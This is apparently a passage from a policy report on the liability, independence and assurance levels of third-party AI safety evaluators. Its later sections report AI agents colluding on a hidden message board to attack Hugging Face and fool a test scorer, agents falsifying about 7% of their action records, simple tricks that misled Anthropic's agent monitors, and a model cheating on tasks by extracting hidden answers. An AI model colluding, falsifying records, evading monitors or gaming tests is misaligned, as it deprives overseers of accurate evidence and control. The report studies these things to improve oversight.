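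Underwriting fees don't count as a conflict of interest, so an AI version of the rule wouldn't apply to an evaluator just because the developer paid it. It would apply if the developer also owned a large stake in the evaluator. A second evaluator would then have to examine the first one's work before release. The second evaluator would probably ask which tools the first had used, and a thorough one would also interview the engineers. This review would be cheaper than replacing the first evaluator, but it would require a second evaluator capable of the work.

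### Who would be liable

The table applies each approach to the hospital example, with the people harmed by the model taking the place of investors or pension savers where necessary.

| Approach | Developer | Directors | Evaluator | Who can sue under the existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Liable, however careful it was | Not liable for the evaluator's finding unless they had reason to doubt it, for example from the email | Liable unless it proves that it tested with reasonable care | Investors |
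| Delaware company law | Not liable; it would usually receive any damages | Protected if they relied in good faith; at risk if they ignored the email or had no system for hearing such warnings | Not liable under these rules, though the developer could sue it for breach of contract | The company, or shareholders on its behalf |
| ERISA | Liable if it relied on the report without reasonable checks | The same, if they made the decision | Probably not liable, because it only gave advice | Plan members, other fiduciaries and the Department of Labor |
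| FINRA Rule 5121 | As under section 11 | As under section 11 | As under section 11; if it had a conflict, a second evaluator would be liable on the same terms | Investors, through section 11; FINRA can also discipline the firms |

The patient can't use any of these laws as they stand. Section 11 would help her most if lawmakers adapted it, because she could recover damages from the developer without proving what its staff knew. The email would matter only if she or the developer tried to make someone else pay.

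### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers of "controls and audits", quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, closely resemble the system for checking American public companies' accounts, which Congress tightened in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, weeks after WorldCom admitted its fraud.

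| Layer in the accord | Counterpart in a public company | Legal duty missing from the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Internal controls over financial reporting | The chief executive and finance chief must certify the company's financial reports, and face prison if they knowingly certify false ones |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit department | The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one |
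| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Independent auditor | The auditor must register with a public oversight board, which inspects its work, and its report is public |
| An independent board committee | Audit committee | The committee must itself hire, pay and oversee the auditor |

The accord commits each company to "partner with" an evaluator but doesn't make the board committee responsible for hiring it. The National Law Review adds that the accord has no penalties or supervising agency and doesn't require companies to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her company sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave out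 both points.

The evaluator's task under the accord is also narrow. It assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", so weak controls could pass, as a weak framework can in Illinois. In the hospital example, the evaluator's task might not cover the missing tools.

The accord may still have legal effects that its signatories didn't intend. A company that said it had kept its commitments when it hadn't could face a claim for misleading the public, and California already accuses OpenAI of breaking its own published policies. The board committee could matter more, because once a company has told its internal team and its evaluator to report to a committee of directors, a serious warning is more likely to reach the directors, and shareholders would find it easier to prove that the directors ignored it.

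Committee members might also face higher expectations than other directors. The lawyer on BarChris's board had to do more than his colleagues because he was closest to the registration statement. *Heightened Standard for the Corporate Audit Committee* (2001) describes cases that held audit committee members to a higher standard of care than other outside directors, and criticises that approach. If courts extended those cases to AI safety committees, well-qualified people might decline to serve on them.

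The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Making the four layers compulsory would help the engineers' warning reach the committee, but the committee could still approve the release and keep the disagreement private. Under public-company law, if an auditor finds a probable illegal act that seriously affects the accounts and the board fails to deal with it, the auditor must report its conclusions to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must do so. A similar rule for AI could require an evaluator to tell a regulator when a board ignores a serious finding, which might prevent an injury rather than settle who pays for it.

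## Whether conflict-of-interest rules keep paid evaluators independent

A duty to report a developer to a regulator is useful only if evaluators are willing to report, and an evaluator that does may never get access to that developer's models again. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep such worries from influencing evaluators' reports, but they deal mainly with fees, investments and jobs. Evaluators also depend on developers for things that are much harder to regulate, such as access to models that nobody else can provide.

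### How evaluators depend on developers

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict. If Accenture wrote a harsh safety report, it could lose the evaluation contract and harm its sales work with Anthropic.

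In a similar arrangement in the 1990s, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while earning hundreds of millions of dollars by installing PeopleSoft's software for other clients. In 2004 an SEC judge barred the firm from taking on new public-company audit clients for six months and ordered it to give up about $1.7 million, although the case didn't depend on any error in PeopleSoft's accounts.

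METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. METR could probably afford to pay for the computing. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments, raised over six months, and the free access it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack was worth less than 1% of that. It would still need OpenAI's permission to use the company's unreleased models.

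METR also disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR deserves some credit for publishing these awkward details, and other evaluators may have the same ties without disclosing them.

METR's Rif Saurous told California senators that evaluators face "soft pressure" because they want to be invited back. Evaluators also told state Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were avoiding saying, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Neither she nor Saurous cited a finding that an evaluator had softened, so their remarks are good evidence of the pressure but not of its effect.

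There is better evidence that developers can limit what evaluators have time to find. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

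Shares are another possible tie, because evaluators recruit from developers. Suppose an engineer leaves Anthropic with shares worth $3 million and joins an evaluator. If her report on Anthropic cut its value by 5%, she would lose $150,000. Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents put departing staff at risk of losing their vested stakes unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. There seems to be no public record of how many of the evaluators' staff hold shares in developers.

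An evaluator may also hope to work for a developer later. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and industry. The median American professor of philosophy, politics or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. Dean Ball, who proposed giving developers legal protection in exchange for audits, joined OpenAI in 2026. Most of Hashim's examples are academics, but developers probably find people who can test a model's hacking ability at least as attractive.

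Evaluators may come to rely more on donations from developers' employees. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's planned share sale would leave its staff with far more to give. Non-profits that work on AI safety are obvious recipients. These gifts wouldn't always encourage leniency, because a donor who works at Anthropic might welcome a harsh report on the company. But an evaluator that depended on them would still be judging its donors' work.

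Evaluators also need developers' staff to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, evaluators can't fix that by being more honest themselves.

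### What the rules forbid and what they still allow

Two California laws, a voluntary standard and the rules for auditors of American public companies all try to manage these ties.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Evaluators that want California to designate them as IVOs | No pay that depends on the result; no operational or management dependence on the developer | Fees at market rates, even if one developer provides most of the evaluator's income |
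| AB 1405 | Registered auditors who check compliance with California law | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work; no job talks during the audit; no staff who worked on the subject for the developer in the past 12 months | Reasonable fees; a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends; former employees from unrelated teams |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators that choose to adopt it | Questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest | In practice, a test that falls short, if the evaluator says so |
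| Sarbanes-Oxley Act and SEC rules | Auditors of US public companies | No shares in the client; no pay that depends on the result; no bookkeeping or design of the client's financial systems; a new lead partner every five years | Fees from the client; tax advice, if the audit committee approves; the same audit firm for decades |

SB 813's ban on result-based pay prevents crude bribes, such as $500,000 for a pass and nothing for a fail. But a developer can lawfully get much the same effect by paying $500,000 either way and rehiring only evaluators whose reports it likes.

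The limits in SB 813 are also weaker than they first look because, according to the text in GovBuddy, they are among the criteria that the Government Operations Agency must "consider" when it decides who can be an IVO. The agency can hardly ignore the sentence on result-based pay, which uses the words "shall not", but it has more room to decide how much dependence is too much. Under the EU's code of practice, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially. SB 813 mentions only operational and management dependence, and has the agency consider whether the IVO ensures that financial relationships don't affect its judgement. Officials would find that much harder to check than a percentage of income.

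Developers will also have a say in the criteria, because the agency has to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The state should consult the engineers because they know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in standards that suit the evaluators they find easiest to work with.

AB 1405 has stricter rules but covers fewer evaluations. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI model needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). That would probably include an audit of whether a developer had followed the safety framework it published under SB 53, but not SecureBio's test of Astra's biology skills, since no California law required OpenAI to limit those skills. Many of the evaluations that matter most to a release decision could therefore fall outside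 the law.

Within its scope, the law deals well with some of the ties. An engineer with $3 million of the developer's shares would almost certainly have an interest "that would reasonably be expected to impair" her independence. Accenture would be a good test of the same wording. If it earned a lot from bringing Anthropic's tools to other businesses, it is hard to see how it could audit Anthropic, but the law sets no threshold for such income. It specifies only that reasonable pay for the audit isn't by itself a disqualifying interest.

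The ban on auditing one's own work addresses conflicts like the one Desai describes, in which an evaluator reviews controls it helped to design. But AB 1405 also asks auditors to suggest, where appropriate, how to fix each problem they find, so an auditor who returned the next year would be checking repairs it had recommended. The ban covers only work that the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated", so advice is presumably allowed, though a very detailed recommendation could come close to design.

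Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them open job talks as soon as the audit ends and start work days later. The remaining 12-month rule covers the period before the audit, and it applies only to people who had a material part in the subject of the audit. It excludes those individuals but not their firm, so the evaluator can send someone else.

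Licensed accountants don't have to follow these independence rules if they comply with their own profession's. This spares them a second set of requirements, but it might let a former employee join an accounting firm's team sooner than the year AB 1405 would otherwise make them wait.

The public will learn little about conflicts of interest from the registry. Auditors have to register their qualifications, services and methods, but the law doesn't require them to list their clients, their staff's shareholdings or the share of income they get from each developer. The law does let people report misconduct to the state and protects auditors' employees who do so. This could help, because colleagues are often the first to know that someone is seeking a job with a developer.

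AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions associated with an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, relies mostly on disclosure. It says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reported under the standard that it had received four, so readers could see how little they could rely on its findings. But disclosure didn't get SecureBio more time, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

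Evaluators are also setting their own standards. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of the organisations with an embedded assessment agreement at OpenAI. This is understandable, because a young profession has few other people to write its standards. American accountants largely supervised their own audits of public companies until 2002.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could see the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when they didn't have to reveal this and about $24 when they did. Having warned people, they seem to have felt freer to exaggerate, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The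 effect may be much smaller in AI evaluation, because these advisers had no professional reputations to lose and readers of AI evaluations are often experts. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict removes the bias.

After Enron collapsed, Congress went beyond requiring disclosure. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling their audit clients several kinds of consulting. It also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Other moves from auditor to client are much less restricted. The client still pays the auditor, and no rule requires it to change firms. Deloitte and its predecessors have audited Procter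 & Gamble since 1890.

The Act requires a board committee to hire the auditor and an oversight board to inspect the auditor's work. These rules would help AI evaluators more than the Act's consulting ban would. Neither California law has an equivalent, or anything like the swaps rule against a dealer introducing the client's adviser.

### When California's rules begin

The auditor registry will open on 1 December 2027, though legal summaries disagree about the date. A law firm's client note on Mondaq gives that date in its list of deadlines but 1 May 2027 in its main text. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, brought forward two separate deadlines, and the note mixes them up.

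| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes how to become an IVO | 1 January 2028 (SB 813) | 1 May 2027 |
| The agency opens the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 (AB 1405) | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors must stop doing covered audits | 1 January 2029 (AB 1405) | Not mentioned |

The order instructs a state agency and doesn't change when private auditors must register. Registration will therefore be voluntary for 13 months. The independence rules apply to registered auditors, so a firm with a serious conflict of interest could avoid them during that time by not registering. A developer that wanted a credible audit could refuse to hire such a firm.

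### What happened when someone else chose and paid the auditor

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Each plant had to hire a private auditor, licensed by the state, to measure its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state's regulator that covered 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

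1. Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from having better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

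This was a randomised trial with a large effect, which is rare in research on auditing. It shows that licensed auditors can mislead the state on a large scale if their clients choose them and nobody rechecks their work. Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the trial can't show which mattered most. A legislator who copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement.

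The smoke-testing result from Gujarat is hard to transfer to AI evaluation. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a legal limit, and a second engineer could check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a model's results depend on the tools an evaluator gives it. If a state assigned evaluators at random, as some people propose, it would keep sending the same few evaluators to the same few companies. Developers can also withhold access to an unreleased model, which plants had no equivalent way to do.

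The back-checks might transfer better to AI. A state could require developers to preserve the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, and pay a second team to repeat part of the tests. Scores that repeatedly fell just short of a developer's danger threshold would also be worth investigating, though with so few models it would take years to tell a pattern from chance.

Credit ratings offer evidence on the effect of who pays an evaluator, considered alone. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, and rose to match them after it began charging issuers. The rise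 came among bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

A change in the economy is unlikely to explain the difference, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout. But the study compares S&P with an agency that issuers were already paying, so it doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate, and S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. The study does suggest that a change of payer can shift professional judgement even when the agency keeps its name and public reputation.

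A common explanation for why credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. An AI evaluator that publishes its reports has the same problem, since a hospital can read a report on a model for free. Users are therefore unlikely to fund public evaluations, so the money would probably have to come from developers, donors or the state.

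Research on company auditors is more reassuring. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied 1,158 American companies in financial distress. Auditors should warn investors if they seriously doubt that a company can survive another year, and the company will usually hate the warning. If fees bought leniency, auditors would have warned less often about the companies that paid them most. The study found no significant link between warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or the total. The researchers thought that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an angry client.

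A later study, however, Blay and Geiger's *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence* (2013), found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors were less likely to warn about distressed companies that paid higher fees. Both studies are observational, so neither can rule out that companies paying high fees differ in some other way. A large company, for instance, pays more and may also find it easier to borrow enough to survive.

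Even if the 2002 result is right, it is probably weak evidence about AI evaluators. A big accounting firm has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm, whereas an evaluator might have only four. Investors can also see within a year or so whether a company failed without warning, and they sue. A mistaken AI evaluation may never be discovered, and its victims would have a much less certain legal claim.

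The Gujarat trial leaves open whether rechecking works if the client still pays, but the inspections that followed Sarbanes-Oxley offer some evidence. Some countries blocked American inspectors from examining local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign firms that were open to inspection. The firms open to inspection issued more warnings about struggling clients and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways. It is still encouraging for AI, because a state could start inspecting evaluators' work long before it agreed on a new way to pay them.

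### Whether strict rules would leave anyone to do the work

The main objection to stricter rules is that they would exclude most of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Andrew Freedman of Fathom estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers. METR says its new conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias". An unskilled evaluator with no ties to developers would do more harm than good, because it would miss dangers and people would trust its results because it was independent.

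Limits on income from a single client show how difficult strict exclusion would be. The international code of ethics for accountants treats a firm as too dependent if one major client provides more than 15% of its fees. After two years above that level, an outsider has to review the audit, and after five the firm generally has to resign. An evaluator paid only by developers, and equally by each, would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is better known for its chips than its models.

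An income limit would rule out almost any evaluator that lived on developers' fees. Some people would welcome that result, which would favour evaluators with other income, such as METR, or the kind of pooled fund that Anthropic says it wants. But if legislators introduced the limit before such a fund existed, they would mostly reduce the supply of evaluators.

The objection is much weaker against the other bans. People excluded for owning shares in the developer could become eligible by selling them. Selling is difficult while a company is private, but Anthropic's planned share sale would make it easier. Bringing back the 12-month wait before an auditor can work for the developer would deter a few ambitious people and might raise evaluators' costs, because their staff would want better pay in return, but most people would stay in the field.

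Bloomfield's point is strongest for past jobs and friendships, which an evaluator can often manage by dividing the work. Someone who left OpenAI six months ago could help design a test of its next model, because she knows where the model's weaknesses are likely to be. A colleague without that history could run the test and write the conclusion.

Developers could also admit several evaluators at once. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for this, and for every group to have full editorial control and the same access as the developer's own safety staff. An evaluator tempted to leave out a finding would have to consider that another might publish it. This is a little like the back-checks in Gujarat, and it can work even if every evaluator has ties to the developer, as long as they don't agree among themselves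 what to leave out.

The shortage of evaluators may ease. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, less than a fifth of the commitments it raised over six months in 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests how models perform on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. With more evaluators to choose from, legislators could exclude more of them and still have enough.

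More evaluators could also mean more pressure on each one, because the number of developers isn't growing nearly as fast. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. An evaluator with thirty rivals is easier to replace than one with three, so a larger field would make it more important that someone other than the developer decides which evaluators get access.

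## Whether an evaluation can support a safety decision

Even an evaluator with no ties to any developer can report only what it could see with the tests and access it had. A board that relies on a report to approve a release needs to know how much the evaluator checked, and so does a judge who later has to decide whether the board was careful. Accountants handle this problem by offering different levels of confidence depending on how much work they did, and some AI researchers want evaluators to do the same.

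### What accountants promise

Accountants check a company's affairs in three main ways:

- In an audit, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion, for example that the accounts are fair in all important respects. The profession calls this reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.
- In a review, the accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense. If all goes well, it reports that it found nothing to suggest that the accounts are wrong. This is limited assurance.
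- Under agreed-upon procedures, the client and the accountant settle the steps in advance, such as matching 50 invoices to bank deposits. The accountant reports the results and gives no opinion, so the reader has to decide whether 48 matches are good enough.

Suppose the evaluator in the hospital example gave the model 200 hacking tasks but not the tools a real attacker would use, and the model failed them all. The evaluator could truthfully say, "The model completed none of the 200 tasks." It could also truthfully say, "We found nothing to suggest that the model could help an attacker," but that would mislead a reader who didn't know about the missing tools. The evaluator would not have done enough work to justify saying, "In our opinion, the model could not seriously help an attacker," which is the kind of statement the board needs.

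AI evaluators don't work under accounting standards, so their work is only loosely comparable to an accountant's. A test score in a developer's launch document is closest to a result from agreed-upon procedures, except that readers often can't find out what the parties agreed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually hire evaluators under confidential contracts and sometimes don't name them.

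METR (2026) went further than reporting scores in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. It stated its belief that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, in wording like an auditor's opinion. But it also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on METR to provide. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. An earlier METR report, which judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement, also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

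A director who reads the report learns what METR thinks of the model, but can't be sure that METR would have been free to publish a different view.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The 48 contributors include Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about whether to protect developers from lawsuits, though contributors didn't have to endorse every claim. Several other contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could get more work if developers adopted the scheme.

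| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an interface, some internal documents, a few staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; a gap between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems in whatever it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
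| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, computer hardware and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

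Brundage and colleagues called the costs loose estimates. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but accepted that such work wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. They wanted AAL-1 to become the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 to be the near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought auditors might be able to reach AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if developers and others invested heavily.

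At AAL-1, an auditor accepts much of what the company tells it without checking. This matters for directors because the law protects them more readily when they rely on an outside expert than when they ignore a warning. If the auditor's conclusion depends on what managers told it, directors who rely on that conclusion are indirectly relying on their own managers. They should ask which facts the auditor checked for itself. AAL-2 partly addresses this problem because the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests.

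An evaluator can also be right about what it tested and still leave the board with the wrong idea of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen:

- The evaluator tests the well-behaved public product, while a riskier model runs inside the company. A test of ChatGPT would have revealed little about the internal agents that attacked Hugging Face.
- The developer changes something afterwards. If an evaluator passes a coding agent that can edit files, and the developer lets it send email a week later, the result no longer covers the product.
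- Safe parts combine badly. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in pieces when software splits the job into small tasks.
- The developer guards its public service well but stores the model itself carelessly, so a thief can take a copy and run it without the safeguards.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by listing the conditions on which its conclusion depends and withdrawing the conclusion when one of them changes. But there is no agreed standard for how much a model must change before it is tested again. If the threshold is too low, evaluators will spend their time retesting trivial updates.

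An audit can also do little for the people it is meant to protect if its scope is too narrow. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An AAL label would show how deeply the auditor had looked, but readers would still need to check that the audit covered the right things.

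### METR inside Anthropic

Two embedded assessments in 2026 gave outsiders far more access than a typical evaluation does. In the first, a METR researcher spent three weeks in March testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One left part of the agents' activity unmonitored, and some simple attempts to mislead the monitors worked reliably. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought an outsider who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot one of the flaws.

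This is good evidence that access matters, but only weak evidence of how well Anthropic supervises its agents overall, because the test covered only some of the monitors and METR's published account doesn't cover how staff handled the monitors' alerts. Anthropic's board could reasonably conclude that the monitoring had serious holes, but not that METR had found all of them.

The exercise doesn't fit neatly into the AALs because METR had the kind of inside access found at the higher levels, but only the staff and time of an AAL-1 audit. A short, deep look at one system can be more useful to the developer than a broad one because it produces a list of things to fix, but it is less useful to a board deciding whether the company is safe enough to go ahead.

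### METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days in July and August investigating at OpenAI's offices. This investigation was separate from the three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring that the two groups also carried out that summer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, why they did it and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

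The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer, not to steal the answers. The investigators also checked records of the agents' actions and found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of them, all of which looked like trials.

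That last finding is a problem for anyone who relies on such an investigation, because the agents being investigated had written some of the evidence. The investigators looked for larger falsifications and found none, but acknowledged that a good enough one might leave no trace.

The original plan was for a two-day visit. The investigators began with about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more records, for a total of about 1,300. Each visit led them to revise the report substantially. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of one of the agents. A board that acted on the first draft would have relied on a much poorer account.

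The investigators couldn't look up data in OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for it. AI agents did much of the analysis, but they produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators also received $400,000 worth of free computing. That amount would cover the cost of a cheap AAL-1 audit, so the estimated costs may be too low for investigations like this one. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

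OpenAI has pointed to independent reports in answering California's lawsuit. METR's report is strong evidence of what the agents did, and it helps the state on one point by confirming that OpenAI failed to keep them apart. But the seven questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it investigated or whether its planned fixes were good enough. The investigators also hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before its release and didn't check its claims. A court would need other evidence to know whether OpenAI had been careful.

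### Promises of longer access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside reviewers continuously and giving them desks, company laptops and much the same permissions as its own risk staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outsiders employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to act on these promises, OpenAI through its embedded programme and Anthropic through an arrangement with Accenture's Faculty.

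Charnock and colleagues argue for continuous assessments because a developer's internal systems change so quickly that findings from a short visit soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a repair works. Charnock and colleagues compare this arrangement with nuclear plants, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors. Those inspectors work for a government agency that can order a plant to shut, whereas an embedded AI evaluator has no such power and stays only as long as the developer honours the agreement. Long stays can also make evaluators too friendly with the staff they are assessing, so the paper suggests having the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings.

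### When the answer depends on how the evaluator counts

Better access doesn't help much if the measurement is ambiguous. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested using the same set-up. Instead of solving some tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test or broke the rules. In one case it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

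METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating as failure, which is METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. This could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.
- Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated gave 71 hours. That removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.
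- Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. This is probably too high as a measure of software skill, although finding a way round the rules is a skill that matters for safety.

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. Under METR's usual method, the developer could release GPT-5.6 Sol without them, but under the other two it couldn't. All three calculations use the same test results, so the board would have to decide how to treat cheating before it could use the evaluation.

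A developer and an evaluator could agree on a method before testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators record their measures and criteria for success in advance, so that nobody can pick the most convenient method afterwards. METR could have published only 11.3 hours, the figure from its usual method. Publishing all three figures was more honest, because the usual figure alone would have hidden how little the test had established.

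METR still judged from other test scores and the long-term trend in AI that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond existing models, so it didn't believe the model had reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but OpenAI had supplied the scores, so its board couldn't treat the conclusion as fully independent confirmation of what its own staff had measured.

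### What to make of reassuring signs

METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly. It found this reassuring, since a company that catches minor misconduct would probably also catch worse. Among other practices, it praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models it used internally. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

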